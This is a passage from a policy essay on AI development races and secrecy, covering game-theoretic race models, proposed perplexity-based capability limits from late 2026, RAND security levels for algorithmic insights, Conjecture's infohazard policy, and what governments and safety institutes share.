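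Suppose *e* = 1, µ = 2, and the leading team has a capability of 1.6. With private information, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 whoever it faces, and the risk is 20%. With public information, the risk depends on the rival's capability. Against a team at 0.4, the leader can see that it is far ahead, so it takes every precaution and runs no risk. Against a team at 1.5, the gap is only 0.1 and the risk is 90%. Revealing capabilities therefore reduces the risk when rivals are far apart but greatly increases it when they are close.

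Which effect is larger on average depends on enmity and on µ. The formulas in the paper give these average risks for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
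| *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains by cutting corners only if doing so tips a close race, but it bears the extra risk whenever it wins. Whether private or public information is safer varies by row. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. As µ grows, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do, so public information becomes more dangerous than private. But public information is safer when enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, as in the fourth row.

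More competitors usually increase the risk. With public information, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. An exception occurs when information is private and µ is high, because a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues cautiously concluded that where enmity or the importance of skill is high, it may help to encourage teams to keep what they know about their own capabilities secret. They added in a footnote that such secrecy can get in the way of trust and make agreements harder to reach. This caveat matters a great deal for restraint, because the model describes what teams do when they have no agreement. It shows the danger of revealing a team's standing to rivals who are free to cut corners, but not what happens if the rivals use the same information to hold one another to a promise.

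Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote in the journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (2016) that the paper's practical value depends on whether its results hold in more realistic models.

### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu and colleagues built such a model with two states instead of several teams. They found that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory very likely.

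Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the team with the higher score always wins, even if its advantage is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the other side get lucky. If *k* is a state's score (capability minus safety), the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57% of the time at *m* = 1, 86% at *m* = 6 and 99.8% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e*, so the older model is the extreme case of the newer one.

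This assumption makes a large difference when two rivals are equally capable. They take no precautions in the older model, but in the newer one each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, the risk is 90% at *m* = 20, 67% at *m* = 6 and zero at *m* = 2. When luck plays a large part, giving up a little safety only slightly improves the chance of winning, so a state that can see it is in a close race has much less reason to give it up.

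States with private information respond more slowly because they do not know whether their rival is close, and a weak state that might be far behind still has reason to gamble. Luck also lets weak states, which take the fewest precautions, win more often. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes safer than private information once *m* falls below about 6.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the older model, a follower with *e* = 1 abandons all precautions to try to catch up, but does no harm because it loses. If losers' tests are dangerous too, the overall risk is higher under all three information conditions, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. The reversal in the ranking of public and private information comes from decisiveness, not from this change.

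The historical evidence that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer in support is mixed. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States responded by building quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might have prevented some of this haste. But when the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed President Eisenhower that the Soviet space programme was further along than American officials had thought, he gave new priority to a satellite project that he had allowed to drift. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours.

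These examples were chosen to fit the model, and the missile case fits it imperfectly. The United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead, but it did not relax and went on to produce more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Khrushchev's boast was also a deliberate lie, which is a different problem from withholding information.

### How decisive the AI race is

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how confidently the competitors can predict the results of their own efforts. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and they continued the project with heavy spending.

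By that standard, AI looks fairly decisive. Language models are first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, notes that researchers can use a model's predictive accuracy to forecast how strong it will be when pretraining ends. If money and chips produce results this predictably, a small advantage in either is worth a lot.

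The results of later training are harder to predict from these figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining. Yet according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A laboratory that seemed level with its rival after pretraining could end up well ahead or behind through luck or unexpected ideas. This makes it less dangerous to reveal how laboratories compare in pretraining than the 2013 model would suggest.

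Both models also have only one prize and one winner. Laboratories that expect to share a market, or to overtake one another repeatedly, have less reason to abandon precautions in any one round. The models fit best if the first developer to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead, which is the case that most worries advocates of restraint.

### The limits proposed in late 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published information about competitive standing that leading laboratories normally keep to themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should track perplexity, which measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of each next piece of text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 2 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers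 usually use the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. He expected new transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, but did not claim to know what they would be. He acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

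On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would be loosened as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They said the limits had to be shared so that cautious laboratories would not be left behind. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, at what they called a real competitive cost.

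Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve, going back to the first Claude model. He welcomed the exchange of data and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift a model's measured loss by changing how they train or test it. A limit on pretraining alone would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

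Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, illustrate the first drawback.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

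Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged that a limit on perplexity would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down. They, too, worried that laboratories could game the limit. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would score badly on ordinary text.

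A laboratory bound by a limit has an incentive to appear less advanced than it is so that it can keep training, whereas Khrushchev bluffed by exaggerating Soviet missile strength. A published number that nobody else can check may mislead rivals as badly as secrecy would.

### What the published curves gave away

Neither company described a training technique. Outsiders learned a good deal all the same.

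Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to calculate how fast log-perplexity had fallen (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The rate was about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about 0.156 a year since then. An improvement of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one. A competitor could infer that OpenAI had found some way to get larger gains from pretraining again, and roughly when.

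Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still brings gains. A developer that had given up on pretraining might resume work on it after seeing the same chart. But the competitors best able to act on this evidence probably had similar evidence from their own models, so the chart was more useful to laboratories further behind. The evidence may also be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's sudden bend is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and notes that the company tested its models on only a small amount of text.

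Anthropic's disclosure revealed that the company had internal models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model was clearly more capable than any Claude on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. In the same report, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and in many cases far fewer.

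The remark about computing power may be more useful to a rival than the curve. Anyone who knows how good a model is and how much computing power went into it can estimate how efficient its maker's methods are. From that estimate, competitors can learn that there are methods worth finding and how much they would gain by finding them, though not what the methods are.

### Showing standing without showing method

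A limit requires developers to compare their absolute levels, which the two published curves do not allow. Each company tested its models on its own text and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Part of the difficulty is that models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide a word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the second model's loss per token will be 23% lower. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that a naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit than it is. OpenAI staff answered that the adjustment is easy. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts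 would correct for the difference in tokens without requiring any laboratory to explain how it trained its models.

But in the race models, the lack of a common scale has an advantage. Curves that show only the pace of improvement leave the gap between rivals uncertain, and the leader drops its precautions when everyone knows the gap is small. A common scale would make the limit enforceable, but it would also reveal the gap. What rivals could learn depends on the form of the disclosure.

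| What a laboratory discloses | What rivals learn about its standing | What they can guess about its methods |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over time, in its own units | How fast it is improving | Whether pretraining is paying off, and since when |
| Loss on a shared set of texts | How far ahead or behind it is in pretraining | Whether pretraining is paying off, and since when |
| Loss on shared texts, with the computing power used | How far ahead or behind it is in pretraining | How efficient its methods are |
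| Whether any of its models has passed the limit | Only whether it has reached that point | Very little |

The last form suits a limit best because a laboratory well short of the threshold would not have to reveal by how much. Rivals could then keep the agreement without learning how close the race was. To trust the answer, though, they would need someone such as an outside auditor to see the full figures. Anthropic has said it will give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

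Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. These disclosures don't reveal techniques to rivals, but the first might encourage competitors to automate their own research if it showed that a leading laboratory had done so successfully. Figures on computing power reveal more when a company also publishes its models' losses, because together they indicate efficiency.

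Limits on capability have two problems that even well-designed disclosure does not solve. First, other laboratories can catch up while the leaders wait at the threshold. If the wait is long enough, *D* falls towards zero, and everyone knows it because everyone has reported reaching the same point. According to the older model, this is the most dangerous moment to resume an unrestricted race, or for one laboratory to break the agreement. Second, the requirement to show safeguards before going further is meant to prevent this danger by stopping developers from trading precautions for speed, but it works only if somebody can refuse permission.

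The other problem is that a laboratory barred from training a stronger model can still look for better ways to train one, as Lorica notes. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, warned that these discoveries would accumulate under the limit and that a rival who stole them could suddenly end the slowdown. The longer a limit on capability alone lasts, the more valuable the hidden methods become. Stein-Perlman preferred caps on computing power, which would restrict research as well as the final training run.

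## Clearances and compartments when an insider may become a competitor

Researchers who develop unpublished methods can resign and take that knowledge with them. Suppose a researcher who helped find a training method that doubles effective compute holds the equivalent of a Q clearance, after investigators found good character, no doubtful associations and no reason to question the researcher's loyalty. The researcher then takes a better job at a domestic rival laboratory that is six months behind. At the growth rates used earlier, the method alone could cut that gap to about three months, even though the investigators made no mistake and no enemy has learned anything.

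Weapons officials could ignore moves between employers because every contractor worked for the same government. A physicist who went from one Manhattan Project laboratory to another was still helping to build the same bomb. For advocates of AI restraint, an employer's plans matter as much as a researcher's character, and a researcher who changes jobs may be working the next day for an employer with very different plans.

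A researcher who leaves can also use a secret without telling it to anyone. At the new laboratory, they can steer colleagues away from experiments that failed at the old one without explaining why. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treated knowledge of what does not work as part of an insight when they sorted the comments of the experts they consulted.

Insiders often become competitors. Dario Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI before he left to co-found Anthropic, now one of its closest competitors. OpenAI said in a court filing that 400 people had left Apple to join it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). In the same filing, it accused Apple of learning about a planned device by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI, which Apple denies. That dispute concerns consumer hardware, but a departing employee can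 take a training method more easily than the design of a device. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies increasingly respond with trade secret suits. These can fail. In June 2026 a court dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because xAI could not show that OpenAI had induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)).

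### Five levels of security

The fullest plan for guarding algorithmic insights comes from a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which drew on the judgements of 20 experts. Ten met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. The experts rated how feasible each method of attack was for each class of attacker and how well defences would work. The RAND team then compared the scores to find where the defences were too weak or too strong. Most of the experts specialised in security, and the study lists only one in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge attacks than how the defences would affect research.

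The study describes 44 methods of attack, ranging from unpatched software to armed break-ins. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The team added six, mainly because people can pass on an insight, unlike a huge file of weights, by talking. The additions include elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation to draw out technical details, and the risk from former employees.

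The experts worried most about people, since employees may let details slip in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events, a major risk that technical controls alone cannot remove. Workshop participants said that even the idea behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. AI researchers are easy targets because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer wants to protect.

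The experts also judged that attackers of every class, including amateurs, could exploit former employees. A former employee may pass on an insight out of conviction, to advance a career at a competitor, or without realising that it is secret. The study's example is a Chinese national whom the US Justice Department accused of uploading an American firm's technical information and leaving to start a technology company. This case fits the aim of keeping knowledge from adversaries. But a citizen who joined a domestic rival without taking any files could speed up AI just as much, and would leave prosecutors with far less evidence.

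Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match five security levels to five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What compartments require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security skill, several days and up to $1,000 | Nothing yet |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
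| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Code names, lists of approved people, a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment, and logs of what passes between them |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the help of a state | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and software that tracks every copy of a sensitive file |
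| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and the full backing of a leading state | Separate buildings and suppliers, and no one who works in two of the most sensitive compartments |

A hypothetical request shows how the levels differ. Dr Chen chooses training data and wants to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. With no compartments, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on a laptop. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary that leaves the recipe out. At level 3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level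 5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe, so the request goes through administrators, and staff deliver the summary on a storage device under a two-person rule.

If Chen left for a rival, the rival would gain only the summary, whereas a member of the recipe team would bring knowledge of the recipe itself. Compartments reduce the number of people whose departure would matter, but they don't protect the employer when one of those people leaves. The study's exit procedures call for the employer to cut off access, recover devices and remind departing employees of their agreements, but those employees will still remember what they learned.

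AI tools can also leak information between compartments. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest part of a secret method to an engineer who has no right to see it. Level 4 bars assistants that run on another company's servers, but an in-house assistant can still leak information this way if it has wider access than its users.

### Attackers ranked by resources

The five classes rank attackers by capability, regardless of motive. Level 3 groups criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees because defending against each takes a similar investment. That makes sense for an organisation deciding how strong its security should be, but the scale leaves out a rival laboratory that never breaks in and instead hires someone who already has the knowledge.

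The plan first requires clearances at level 5, where the company limits specific insights to people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, and does not routinely share them with foreign governments or foreign staff. This would admit a cleared American who planned to join a competitor while excluding a British researcher who had promised never to use the insight.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave companies to decide which insights to protect. They tell companies to weigh, among other things, how much harm an insight could enable, how soon others would find it anyway, and the overall pace of AI development. A company could adopt level 3 either to slow the field or to win the race.

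Stronger protection also slows research. Levels 1 and 2 impose little burden. At level 3, researchers can no longer use their own devices, and software monitors for unusual behaviour. Level 4 adds travel rules, reviews of publications, and a duty to report personal relationships that could expose someone to pressure. At level 5, nobody works remotely on protected insights, and some staff may have to live on site. The ban on working in two top compartments is especially awkward in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

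The experts disagreed about whether these sacrifices were worthwhile, though they generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it would require sacrifices. Nobody measured how many months a laboratory would lose. If only the leader adopted level 5, the delay could reduce the lead it was trying to protect, because less secretive rivals would continue at full speed. An advocate of restraint would welcome a slowdown that affected every leading laboratory, but would have little reason to want one that affected only the most careful.

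### A policy for keeping secrets from everyone

The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, covers information that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Conjecture wanted to keep such information from "anyone" who didn't need it, friend or enemy, because each new person who knows it creates more chances for it to spread.

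Every project is secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while members of named groups, such as the whole company or another laboratory, may know about a private one. Each secret or private project has a document that lists who knows what. A coordinator has access to everything and settles disputes about whom to tell. At that time the coordinator was the chief executive, Connor Leahy.

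Conjecture's rules favour secrecy when there is doubt. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret, and a coordinator who wants to refuse a request for secrecy must justify the refusal. A project can move from secret to private only if every member and the coordinator agree. It can be published only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. Because any member can block release, a secret becomes harder to publish as more people know it. US nuclear officials, by contrast, must resolve significant doubt in favour of release.

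Conjecture also told employees not to reveal that it was using, or was even interested in using, an already published technique for training models faster, because its interest might have led others to try the technique.

Conjecture would fire an employee who deliberately leaked a secret, and staff were to sign nondisclosure agreements. Between organisations, it relied mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation, which it thought was strong enough because few people worked on AI safety. These penalties weaken when someone leaves. A person who has already resigned can't be fired, and a researcher who joins a company in a hurry to build better models may no longer care much what safety researchers think. The rules also cover only disclosure, so they don't limit how Conjecture itself may use what it finds.

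### Thirty people and one secret

Conjecture justified its short lists with some arithmetic. If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *r*, all of them keep it with probability *r*ⁿ. For 30 people, that probability is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95% and 4% at 90%.

| Reliability of each person | 5 people | 30 people | 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 55% |
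| 95% | 77% | 21% | 5% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | 0.2% |

The last column shows how staff turnover can increase the number of people who know a secret. A company with 30 employees that replaces six of them each year, and tells each newcomer the secret, will have told 60 people after five years, though it still employs only 30. Conjecture's policy partly accounts for this. When an existing project becomes secret, the company keeps a separate list of people who know about it but no longer work on it.

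Compartments limit how much one person can leak, but the formula shows that they don't make a leak less likely. Suppose a company has six secrets and divides its 30 employees into six groups of five, each of which knows one secret. A careless employee can then give away only one secret. If each employee is 95% reliable, each secret is safe with probability 77%, but the chance that all six are safe is still 21%, the same as if every employee knew all of them.

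Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if people's lapses are independent. Conjecture's own list of dangers suggests they aren't, since it includes stress, isolation, and frightening or long-running projects, all of which can affect a whole team. A rival might also hire several members of a team at once.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company stays calm and everyone is 99% reliable, and a 10% chance that it runs into trouble and everyone is only 59% reliable. Average reliability is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 keep the secret is 67%, about three times what the simple formula gives, because the failures cluster in the bad case. In that case about twelve people talk, compared with an average of one or two if lapses are independent. The formula can therefore overstate the chance of a leak and understate how many people may talk if the company runs into trouble.

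Reliability may also depend on group size. If people take less care when they know that many colleagues share a secret, *r* falls as *n* rises, and the true odds for large groups are worse than those in the table. The odds also worsen with time. As Conjecture notes, it is easier to keep a secret for a month than for ten years.

The percentages are hypothetical. They also count every slip as a total failure, although a hint dropped to someone without chips may do no harm. The case for short lists still holds, because adding a person never makes a secret safer unless that person helps to guard it.

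### Sharing among people who make a pledge

Short access lists slow research, including research that could make AI safer. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. Nate Soares of MIRI, which had itself stopped publishing much of its research, wrote in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that if they succeeded, they would probably learn how to make models much more capable before they learned enough to make them safe. He proposed that access depend on a promise, with people from many organisations sharing their findings freely with one another and committing not to use them to advance the most capable AI.

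Soares did not want interpretability research to become secret right away. He guessed that the field in 2023 was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. He thought it was much more urgent to stop publishing work aimed directly at making AI more capable.

In a pledge, members say what they will do with the knowledge, which a clearance does not cover. But it is hard to tell whether they keep their word. Everyone can see when a member publishes a secret, but if a member quietly uses one to improve an employer's training run, outsiders see only that the company's new model is better. Companies often release better models, and this one may have found the same method independently.

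A network could use the canary trap, which is part of RAND's level 4, and give each member a slightly different version of a training recipe. If one version turned up at a rival, its quirks would identify the source. This works for documents and exact settings, but a competent engineer who rebuilt the idea from memory would not reproduce the quirks. The surest check would be to inspect the code of every member's employer, which few companies would allow. The network would therefore rely mainly on members' concern for their reputations, which deters only breaches that somebody is likely to discover.

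The pledge becomes even harder to keep when members change employers. A member may join a leading laboratory to make its models safer and then find that a manager wants the same findings for the next training run. The network could exclude everyone at such laboratories, but it would then lose many of the people with the best access to powerful models. Admitting them would mean relying on promises that conflict with their employers' interests.

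The network could stop sending new findings to anyone who took such a job, and ask them to wait before working on related methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a similar cooling-off period at level 5 for staff who move between compartments. Non-compete clauses, where lawful, could impose one on people who leave a company. A six-month wait would protect an idea that others were likely to find within weeks, but it would do little for one like the transformer, which stayed valuable for years.

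Replies to Soares raised different doubts. One commenter expected a pledge to attract mainly people who already worried about AI, leaving the fastest work to those who thought more capable systems would automatically be safe. Another compared interpretability to software that improves because thousands of people use it and complain, and would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for good tools that let everyone look inside their models.

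The second objection is strong when progress comes from many small improvements to shared tools, but weaker when it comes from one compact idea that a small group can develop in private. A network could publish its tools and hold back the occasional finding that would speed up training, but its members would have to agree on which findings those were. One commenter replied that they couldn't separate the two, because the ability to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability. Another suggested working only with people under nondisclosure agreements and keeping central lists of trusted people and organisations, which would bring back something like clearances with a different test for admission.

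### Misconduct inside a compartment

Tight compartments also limit who can object to what a laboratory is doing. Without them, an engineer on another team might notice that a project was skipping safety tests, or that managers had used a supposedly withheld method in a training run. At RAND's level 5, that engineer would not know who worked on the project. Conjecture wanted to hide even the number of secret projects from people with no need to know. Groves's deputy valued wartime secrecy partly because it kept other officials from interfering, and a laboratory manager in a hurry could value compartments for the same reason.

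Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, from level 2, staff be able to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of punishment. An employee who thinks a project is reckless but not insecure would need a broader right. The monitoring could also deter such an employee, because level 3 software flags unusual access to files and level 4 surveillance extends to the content of messages. Someone collecting evidence of misconduct may therefore look much like someone preparing to steal a method.

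At Conjecture, the coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, and people who know the secret can observe the process. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in line takes over, and the company may bring in outside reviewers. These rules are designed for leaks, so they offer less help if the coordinator, who also runs the company, keeps a secret to race ahead with it.

An outside inspector could be told what each project was for, how much computing power it used and which safety tests it had passed, but not how its methods worked. RAND's level 5 already includes administrators who handle requests between compartments without seeing the technical content. But even from a list of purposes, a rival could learn which lines of research a leading laboratory thought worth pursuing, the kind of hint that Conjecture tried to hide. A competitor might therefore want to hire the inspector,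 as it might other insiders.

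## Sharing with allies, governments and safety researchers

A weapons programme admits outsiders who can help it and will keep its secrets, and Britain was admitted on that basis. Advocates of AI restraint would also ask what an outsider might build with the knowledge. An allied ministry may pass a new training method to its country's AI company, and a friendly laboratory will probably use it in its next model, but an auditor may have no models to improve.

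### A joint project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models together, an arrangement close to the wartime partnership with Britain. Belfield expected training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. Belfield argued that a joint project would be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

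The partners would move frontier training into facilities with extensive security controls. Belfield judged security by RAND's five levels and noted that in 2024 no company had reached even level 3. To reach levels 4 and 5, companies might need help from their country's intelligence agencies. Chips would be the reward for joining, because training a frontier model requires a great many of them.

Belfield's plan has five stages: agree on a pilot project, run it, invest more as results come in, bring in the remaining projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. The fourth stage matters most for restraint because, until then, the companies in the pilot still compete outside it, and their researchers could take what they learn back to their employers. The partners could reduce this risk by limiting the pilot to methods they all already have, much as US law limits the exchange of weapons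 data to countries that have made substantial progress on their own.

Merging in the other projects would remove the friendly competitors, but the partners might still use their lead to get further ahead, as with Aschenbrenner's merged project. An agreement with adversaries would give the partners a better reason to wait, but Belfield puts it last.

The plan also depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if methods improved significantly, because a laboratory outside the partnership could then get more from the chips it already had. Controlling chips therefore works best if the partners also keep their algorithmic insights to themselves.

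### What safety institutes tell one another

Governments began setting up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes should share with the others in their international network. Those two have the most to share because leading developers work in their countries.

Under Thurnherr's test, officials mainly ask whether the information might be sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance capability research or increase risks to national security. The answers put each kind of information into one of three tiers. Thurnherr did not ask how much the information could speed up an ally's own AI development even if the ally kept it secret. Adding that question would put some items in different tiers.

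| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information | Likely help to a discreet ally that builds models |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, testing software, lessons on running an institute | Little |
| Decide case by case | Early safety research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed testing methods, test results for released models | Some, especially from safety research |
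| Do not share with the whole network | Test results for unreleased models, and access to those models | Some, because they show what is possible |
| Do not share with the whole network | Algorithmic secrets, private datasets and model weights | A great deal |
| Do not share with the whole network | Detailed reports of cyber attacks on laboratories | Little |

Thurnherr suggests that the two institutes might still share the most sensitive material with particular trusted allies. That would be enough for a country worried about leaks to enemies, but it could still help competitors. France, for example, belongs to the network and is home to the AI developer Mistral. If French officials told Mistral about a secret training method, the company could build better models even if the method never reached an enemy.

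Thurnherr warns that even test results, if leaked, may guide rivals towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. If tests showed that an unreleased model could find software flaws far better than its size would suggest, a rival who saw the results would not learn how the model was trained, but would know that the method was worth paying to find. Once the model is on sale, anyone can see what it does, so Thurnherr moves its test results from the most sensitive tier to the middle one.

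Officials can't easily separate safety research from capability research, because many safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more reliable. Sharing testing methods is also risky. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to get it to try, and a criminal could use the same techniques.

Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. Nine other institutes that were each 95% reliable would all keep a secret only 63% of the time, by the same arithmetic that leads Conjecture to keep its lists short. Companies might react by telling their own institute less, which would hurt it badly if it had no power to compel them. Thurnherr also sees a drawback in sharing too little, because institutes waste effort repeating one another's work. Some repetition is useful, though, since several institutes should check important results.

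### What the home government sees

Unlike the Manhattan Project's secrets, which the US government owned, today's most advanced AI models belong to private companies, so officials have had to arrange to see them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review of the strongest models before release. Officials finished the review framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it.

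Sources described some of the framework's contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials would review a model for 30 days before its release. The model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have only limited access during the review.

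If that limit is strict and applies to the developer's own staff, it would briefly prevent a developer from using its best model to speed up its own research, something wartime need-to-know rules did not do. The effect would probably be small, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, and by then staff may have been using them for months. The framework also excludes open models, which anyone can download and study.

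#### Who may read the rules

Officials went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August. Participants included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the newsletter TMD. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent.

Critics from left and right objected. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups accepted that officials might have to keep some parts secret, but asked them to publish the standards, requirements and procedures. They argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and leave Congress without information it needed to write laws. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators asked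 how officials would decide which models were a risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026).

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that a records request by the group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages, but that they disclosed very little of the framework. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed who had access to the framework among the things outsiders did not know.

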